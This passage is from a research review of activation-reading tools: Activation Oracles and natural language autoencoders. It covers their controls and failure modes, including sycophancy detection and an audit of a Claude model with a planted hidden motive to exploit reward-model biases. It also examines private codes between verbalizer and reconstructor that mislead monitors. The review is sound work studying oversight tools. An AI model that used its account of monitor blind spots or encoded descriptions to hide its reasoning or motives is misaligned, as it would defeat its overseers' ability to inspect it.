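The guessing rate also matters for a companion experiment, in which the inspected model had learned all 200 profiles and the decoder only 160. Tested on the other 40 people, the fine-tuned decoder averaged 24%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a decoder must share the inspected model's knowledge to describe it. But the decoder had never seen these 40 people, so it couldn't have recalled their profiles, though it did share the inspected model's vocabulary, including words like "Veloria" and "zephyrball".

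If guessing gives about 10%, the decoder was reading some facts from the activations once it had the words to express them. If some answers are common enough for guessing to reach 25%, there is no evidence that it read anything. Testing the decoder on people neither model had learned about would measure the guessing rate directly.

### Activation Oracles on the shuffled profiles

Karvonen and colleagues responded by testing whether broader training would help. The original dataset wasn't public, so they built their own version with 100 people. They used only shuffled profiles, which remove the clues in a name but keep words that every model knows.

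Full training raised accuracy on the open models from about 5% to 14%. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35% and was about the same for all training mixtures. The oracle had no access to the profiles and the names didn't help, so a score well above guessing must come from the activations. Such a score is better evidence of privileged information than any score on the currency or athlete questions.

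It is less clear how far 14% exceeds guessing. Many answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving one of these would be right 3% to 5% of the time, and always giving a more common answer would be right more often. The untrained decoder's 5% may be too low a baseline, because that decoder often fails to answer the question at all. A better baseline would be the trained oracle's accuracy when it reads another person's activations.

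The highest achievable score is also uncertain. The inspected models answered more than 80% of open questions about the profiles, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. Yet the oracles did better than the inspected Llama and Qwen models on the yes-or-no questions, so a model's activations can contain information about a fact that the model fails to use in one question format.

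Karvonen and colleagues could not train probes on their own data because too few people shared each answer. For comparison, they cite the linear probes of Li and colleagues, which averaged 25% on the expanded fantasy profiles. The 25% is a poor estimate of the ceiling for two reasons. The probes chose among at most ten answers, so guessing alone would give them 10% or more, while the oracle had to answer an open-ended question. The probes were also trained on only 160 people, with 4,096 input values per person and five iterations of the fitting procedure, so better-trained probes might have scored considerably higher.

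### Released oracles on safety tasks

Tests with invented people rely on unusual fine-tuning. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) applied the released oracles for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to ordinary versions of those models. The answers were often too vague to check or confidently wrong. On a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle wrote about fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

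**Censored topics.** Qwen3 models contain knowledge of events that the Chinese government censors, but often give false answers about them or refuse to discuss them. Jakkli and colleagues used prompts about Falun Gong, Tiananmen Square and the detention of Uyghurs, and asked the oracle whether the model was hiding anything. The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that was given the conversation as text also detected it in 5 of 9.

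These numbers are too small to show that activations made the oracle worse, but they show that it could give the right answer without them. The oracle began as a copy of Qwen, so its weights already encode the censored facts, and fine-tuning seems to have made it more likely to state them. An accurate account of Tiananmen from the oracle is therefore not evidence that the inspected model's layer contains those facts.

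Jakkli and colleagues collected about 2,300 points where Qwen3-32B was about to reconsider its reasoning, often by writing "Wait", and asked the oracle what the model was unsure about. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, this fell to about 5%.

They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model backtracked for a different reason, but kept the same tokens at the positions where the oracle read activations. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked only the last digit. Both continued with "Wait", but the oracle's answer changed from mentioning algebraic identities to mentioning doubts about the digits beyond the last one.

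The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of the 15 cases. In all eight, it repeated a keyword that appeared just before the tokens it was reading. It must have used the activations, because the tokens were identical. But it may have recovered only the recent text, which attention had carried forward. The test also can't rule out a deeper reading, since the words just before a "Wait" often describe what the model is unsure about.

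**Missing information.** In another test, Jakkli and colleagues inserted identical phrases, such as "That means we only need to", into the model's reasoning about solvable and unsolvable versions of the same problem. The solvable version of one problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while the unsolvable version gave only the area. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 pairs. It classified 59% of the solvable problems as missing information.

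This is strong evidence that the oracle's verdict depended on the wording. It is weaker evidence about the layer, because the model may not have been representing the missing width when it wrote such a neutral phrase. A probe that could separate the two versions from the same activations would show that the oracle had missed something.

**Arithmetic.** When the inspected model was about to answer an arithmetic problem without written reasoning, the oracle predicted "10" or "12" whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. The correct number might still have ranked high among the oracle's candidates, but Jakkli and colleagues did not check this rigorously. The answer might also have been absent from the activations the oracle read. Those came from halfway up the model, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the result of a simpler calculation appeared only in the final layers of Opus 4.5.

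The oracle also had to detect sycophancy, here meaning that a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentioned the preference. Its AUC was 0.60 when it read the whole reply, compared with 0.77 for a probe. The probe's score is probably too high, because Jakkli and colleagues tested it on its training examples.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026), which introduced AObench, attributes poor results of this kind largely to the oracle's tendency to answer "no". That tendency can't explain an AUC of 0.60, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for answering "yes". The paper's own AUC of 0.83 came from a smaller Qwen model, and the sycophancy test in the original study had only 10 prompts of each kind, so either difference could account for the gap between the two AUCs.

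### Where some signal remained

The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. When they predicted the previous tokens in a chain of reasoning, they scored 0.45 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct tokens. A language model that saw only the text of the tokens whose activations the oracles read scored 0.20. For the next tokens, the oracles scored 0.38 and the language model scored 0.30. The activations carried information about the surrounding text, as one would expect if the oracles had learned text inversion.

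In a multiple-choice test, the oracle picked the correct reason for backtracking 66% of the time, while a language model given only the text of those tokens did so 47% of the time. The test had 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

In the most interesting success, Jakkli and colleagues steered the model by adding a weak "pirate" direction to its activations while it answered a question about its day. At the lowest strength they describe, the reply was almost the same as usual, and a language model reading it detected nothing unusual, but the oracle mentioned "the mysteries of the sea". The oracle could not have got this from the text or from general knowledge, so it must have read the added direction. However, the result covers only one concept in one model, and the researchers added that concept themselves. Fine-tuning a model on a secret may add a similarly consistent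 direction, which could be why oracles do better on models with planted secrets than on ordinary ones.

The conference version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends two standard checks: running the oracle without activations, and using tasks that text inversion can't solve.

### A stronger text baseline and a check on failures

An ordinary model that reads the prompt may lose to an oracle because it has had less training on the questions. To remove this advantage, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same objective as the oracle, but gave it all the text up to the relevant point instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and say they are too uncertain to treat it as strong evidence.

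If the result held on every task, there would be little reason to use an oracle to monitor a model whose text is available. An oracle could still help establish whether a particular activation contains some information, or compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them, so the extra capacity of a language model brought no clear gain for yes-or-no properties with labelled examples.

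AObench includes a version of the identical-tokens test, which checks whether an oracle's answers change meaningfully when the same tokens come from different contexts. The improved oracles did significantly better on it than the original ones, so at least part of the original oracles' insensitivity to context came from the decoder.

Controls are also needed when a decoder fails. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that each have a blind spot for one concept. The oracle with a blind spot for "flag" gave the right word an average probability of 0.25. Switching off its adapter in layers 18 to 23 raised this to about 0.73. Switching off the adapter in the first six layers reduced it almost to zero, so the oracle needed the adapter in those layers to read activations or to answer in the right format.

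The inspected model was the same throughout, so the low probability can't show that its activations lacked "flag". The higher probability would be better evidence that they contained it if, with part of the adapter switched off, the oracle still gave "flag" a low probability for activations from unrelated text. Otherwise, switching off that part might just make the oracle more likely to output "flag" for any activations.

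Each of these controls guards against a different false conclusion about a layer:

| Control | False conclusion it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Give the decoder the input text in place of the activations | The layer reveals something that the prompt does not |
| Ask the question without activations, or with activations from another input | The answer came from this layer, when the decoder already knew it or guessed it |
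| Answer from text rebuilt from the layer | The model must have worked out the answer by this layer, when the preserved prompt is enough |
| Teach the inspected model facts that contradict what the decoder expects | The layer encodes a person's country, when the decoder inferred it from the name |
| Teach the decoder facts that the inspected model lacks | The layer encodes a fact, when it holds only a name that the decoder recognizes |
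| Keep the tokens and change what came before them | The layer represents the model's uncertainty, when the decoder is reacting to the wording |
| Read the same activations with a probe or a differently trained decoder | The layer lacks the information, when the first decoder couldn't extract or express it |

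## Evidence from decoders trained to reconstruct the activation

Activation Oracles are trained on questions with known answers, and a decoder can often find those answers by text inversion. A natural language autoencoder is instead trained to reconstruct the activation itself. One language model, the verbalizer, describes the activation in text, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

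### From an activation to text and back

Both models start as copies of the inspected model. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, which asks for a description but poses no specific question. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one being read, and a trained affine map turns its state at the last token into the rebuilt activation. Training minimizes the average squared error, where $h$ is the activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is the description, and AV and AR are the verbalizer and the reconstructor:

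$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The usual score, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), compares this error with that of always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

An FVE of 0.7 means that the error is 30% of what the constant guess would give.

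An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token, so training begins with a warm start on lists written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads a truncated text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. It is never given the activation, so the lists are informed guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

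The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. It samples several descriptions of each activation $h$, and each description $z$ receives a reward of $-\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$. Training makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely, while a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier style. The reconstructor is trained at the same time by ordinary regression on the same descriptions. The finished autoencoders had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

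### Why an invented detail may cost nothing

Training on reconstruction could discourage a powerful decoder from making false claims about the activation. If the activation at the token "States" encodes the United States and the verbalizer writes "Japan", the reconstructor should produce the wrong vector and the reward should fall. The verbalizer's prompt also gives no hint of an expected answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give its claims more weight than an oracle's replies to leading questions.

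But the pressure against invention is weaker than it seems. The reconstructor with the lowest squared error outputs the average activation for a given description, $\mathbb{E}[h \mid z]$. Suppose a description consists of an accurate gist $g$ and a detail $d$ that the verbalizer makes up without regard to the activation. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid g, d] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid g]$$

The best reconstructor ignores invented details, so including one doesn't raise the reconstruction error unless it takes up space that a useful statement could fill. An invented detail also raises the error while the reconstructor still responds to it.

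Facts the decoder infers can even raise the reward. If the layer encodes only the United States, mentioning the dollar still helps, because the reconstructor can associate the dollar with the country.

The verbalizer could also just describe the input text. Descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens, so it can't copy a long text in full, but the most recent words are enough to reconstruct much of the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that read the activations at 12 positions. An FVE in the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report could therefore come largely from recent text.

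### Informativeness over the course of training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, and scores improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification task. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout but did best on four of the five tasks, so FVE is a poor way to compare autoencoders for different models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model that read the full input would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests don't measure privileged information.

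Longer training doesn't always help. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, results on every test improved sharply over the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a mathematics problem that Qwen3-8B had solved without written reasoning, and less useful for dating old prose. Reconstruction kept improving, so the verbalizer had apparently replaced some of this information with details that reduced the error more.

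Bazzani and Mossing's result on hidden knowledge is more informative than most because they also tested how well the model could answer from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the information was in the text but Qwen could not readily report it. Qwen may have already inferred the answer, which the verbalizer then decoded, or the verbalizer may have inferred it from traces of style in the activation. A copy of Qwen trained to describe texts, without activations, would be a stronger baseline.

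### Claims that the reconstruction ignores

Descriptions often include details that the text contradicts. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, a judge found support in the text for 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people, places or other entities, and 24% of claims about finer details. Many false claims were close to the truth, such as one that named a king of the right dynasty whom the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

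Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so recurrence is a more practical guide.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed specific claims to false alternatives in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The score, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84 for the original descriptions. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims affected it noticeably when changed. This is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Changing the whole description was more revealing:

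| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The score depends on the general meaning and hardly at all on most individual facts. When the reconstructor received the input text instead of the description, it scored only 0.27, partly because it had never trained on raw text. This low score therefore doesn't conflict with the 12-token result.

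### Private codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor could also develop a code that outsiders misread. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as swapping "dollar" and "yen" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies $\sigma$ to its descriptions and the reconstructor undoes it, the round trip is unchanged:

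$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}$$

The FVE is identical, but the descriptions now name the wrong currency. The proof shows only that such a code is possible. Training may not produce one, and the warm start favours ordinary English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their parts and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But a code in which "yen" consistently stood for "dollar" would go undetected, because it would survive a paraphrase or a French translation.

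Dingeto found codes of that kind in small transformers trained on artificial stories. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror, but the reconstruction still scored 0.94, and changing either false detail made it worse. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. A reconstructor trained separately from the pair depended far less on the false details, though it still responded to true ones.

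Tests with an outside reconstructor are less worrying for larger models. Denamganaï used a reconstructor trained for Gemma-3-12B to compare descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations with true and false accounts of the conversation. This reconstructor separated the true accounts from the false ones about as well as Qwen's own did. In the reverse test, Gemma's own reconstructor did better by 12 percentage points, but only when the true account kept its original wording.

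### Starting from deliberately false descriptions

If training for reconstruction guaranteed truth, it should correct a verbalizer that starts out writing falsehoods. Denamganaï discusses an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that tested this by changing only the descriptions used in the warm start. In the normal version, Claude described each text as plausibly as it could, while in another it had to write false statements related to the text. A judge then scored how many claims were true of the text; the researchers called such claims plausible.

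| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

After reinforcement learning, the false descriptions reconstructed the activation nearly as well as the normal ones, with an FVE of 0.68, but they were barely more truthful, and more than 99% of their claims were implausible. The normal descriptions became less truthful, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that truthfulness stayed flat for Claude. A high FVE therefore doesn't guarantee that a description is true.

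Training did remove material that carried no information. In another version, every warm-start description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, but the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. When Claude instead wrote a love of Carthage into each description, mentions of the city fell to 0.6% of descriptions within 200 steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so these remarks took up space that could have held details useful for reconstruction. False statements that vary with the text can survive because they may still help identify the activation.

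Even in the false descriptions, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, including when it invented everything else. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the part of each description about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67. Together with Bazzani and Mossing's 12-token result, this suggests that recent words account for much of the variance. The experiment used one fairly small model and 20,000 documents, so the percentages may not carry over to larger autoencoders. The 7.6% is far below the rates for Opus 4.6.

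### What changes with the layer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read most models about two thirds of the way up, but in one test the choice of layer changed what the descriptions covered. The test used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit flaws in the reward models that score its answers. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. When an autoencoder was trained just below the middle layer, its descriptions mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes the Oxford study itself. Autoencoders trained two thirds of the way up described individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the reward models behind them. Earlier research with another method had also found a feature for reward-model bias near the middle but not in later layers.

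The verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it may have supplied the Oxford study from its own weights. This doesn't easily explain the difference between layers if both verbalizers began with the same knowledge. But it does complicate an auditing result in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), where an agent with an autoencoder and no access to the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Using the same verbalizer on an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often it mentions reward models without help from the activations.

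The layer used in training isn't always the best one to read. Bazzani and Mossing trained an autoencoder on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. On six models with secret words, it revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24. When they added a concept's direction at layer 12, the autoencoder also named the concept more often from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

Dingeto tested whether simpler readouts could recover the correct value for 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token. The logit lens ranked that token in its top 50 in 0.6% of cases at the layer the autoencoder read and in 10.1% near the top of the model. A linear probe found it in about 5% of cases at both depths. Since the probe's rate did not rise, the increase with the logit lens may reflect a change towards the output format rather than facts becoming available late.

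### Comparison with other readouts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers to answer questions, as in an Activation Oracle. Starting from an autoencoder's verbalizer worked better than starting from an untrained copy of the model, but more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help. Context prediction on the preceding tokens took less compute and was often as good a preparation. The benefit may therefore come from general practice at reading activations rather than from the reconstruction objective.

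Denamganaï compared the autoencoder's descriptions with other readouts by testing how well each helps a language model tell a true account of a conversation from false versions with one or two claims changed. The score measures improvement over using evidence from the wrong conversation, from 0% for no improvement to 100% for perfect ranking. With the transcript, the language model scored almost 100%. On Gemma-3-12B, it scored 26% with the autoencoder's descriptions and 19% with an Activation Oracle's answers. With the logit lens, it scored at most 7%. The oracle received only the generic request "Describe this text", so its score understates what it could do with targeted questions.

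The same reader was much better at matching descriptions to the right conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, it ranked the correct description above descriptions of other conversations 86% of the time (chance is 50%). Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same distinction in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*: a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly.

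### From the layer's contents to what the model uses

A high FVE on new text shows that the description carries much of the information that distinguishes one activation from another, at least for that reconstructor. It doesn't show which statements carry that information, whether they are true, or whether the model uses the information. FVE gives most weight to high-variance directions, but the model's output may depend on a direction that hardly varies.

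Interventions give more direct evidence that the model uses the information in a description. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit-related words in a description with mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Its output is therefore sensitive to the direction that the reconstructor associates with the edit. But adding a direction for "mouse" might change the ending even if the original state had held no plan to write "rabbit", so the result doesn't fully confirm the description.

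In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that made odd answers more common than a random direction did. The edit didn't name the desired answer, so a simple boost to a word can't explain the effect.

Descriptions can also omit information that influenced the model. Denamganaï gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then asked the same questions without it to see whether the hint had changed the answer. On one set of questions, a linear probe on the activations predicted whether the answer had changed, with an AUC of 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.87 for Gemma-3-12B. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The test covered only one token position, so descriptions from other positions might have mentioned it, but at that position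 the lack of a mention was not evidence that the hint had no influence.
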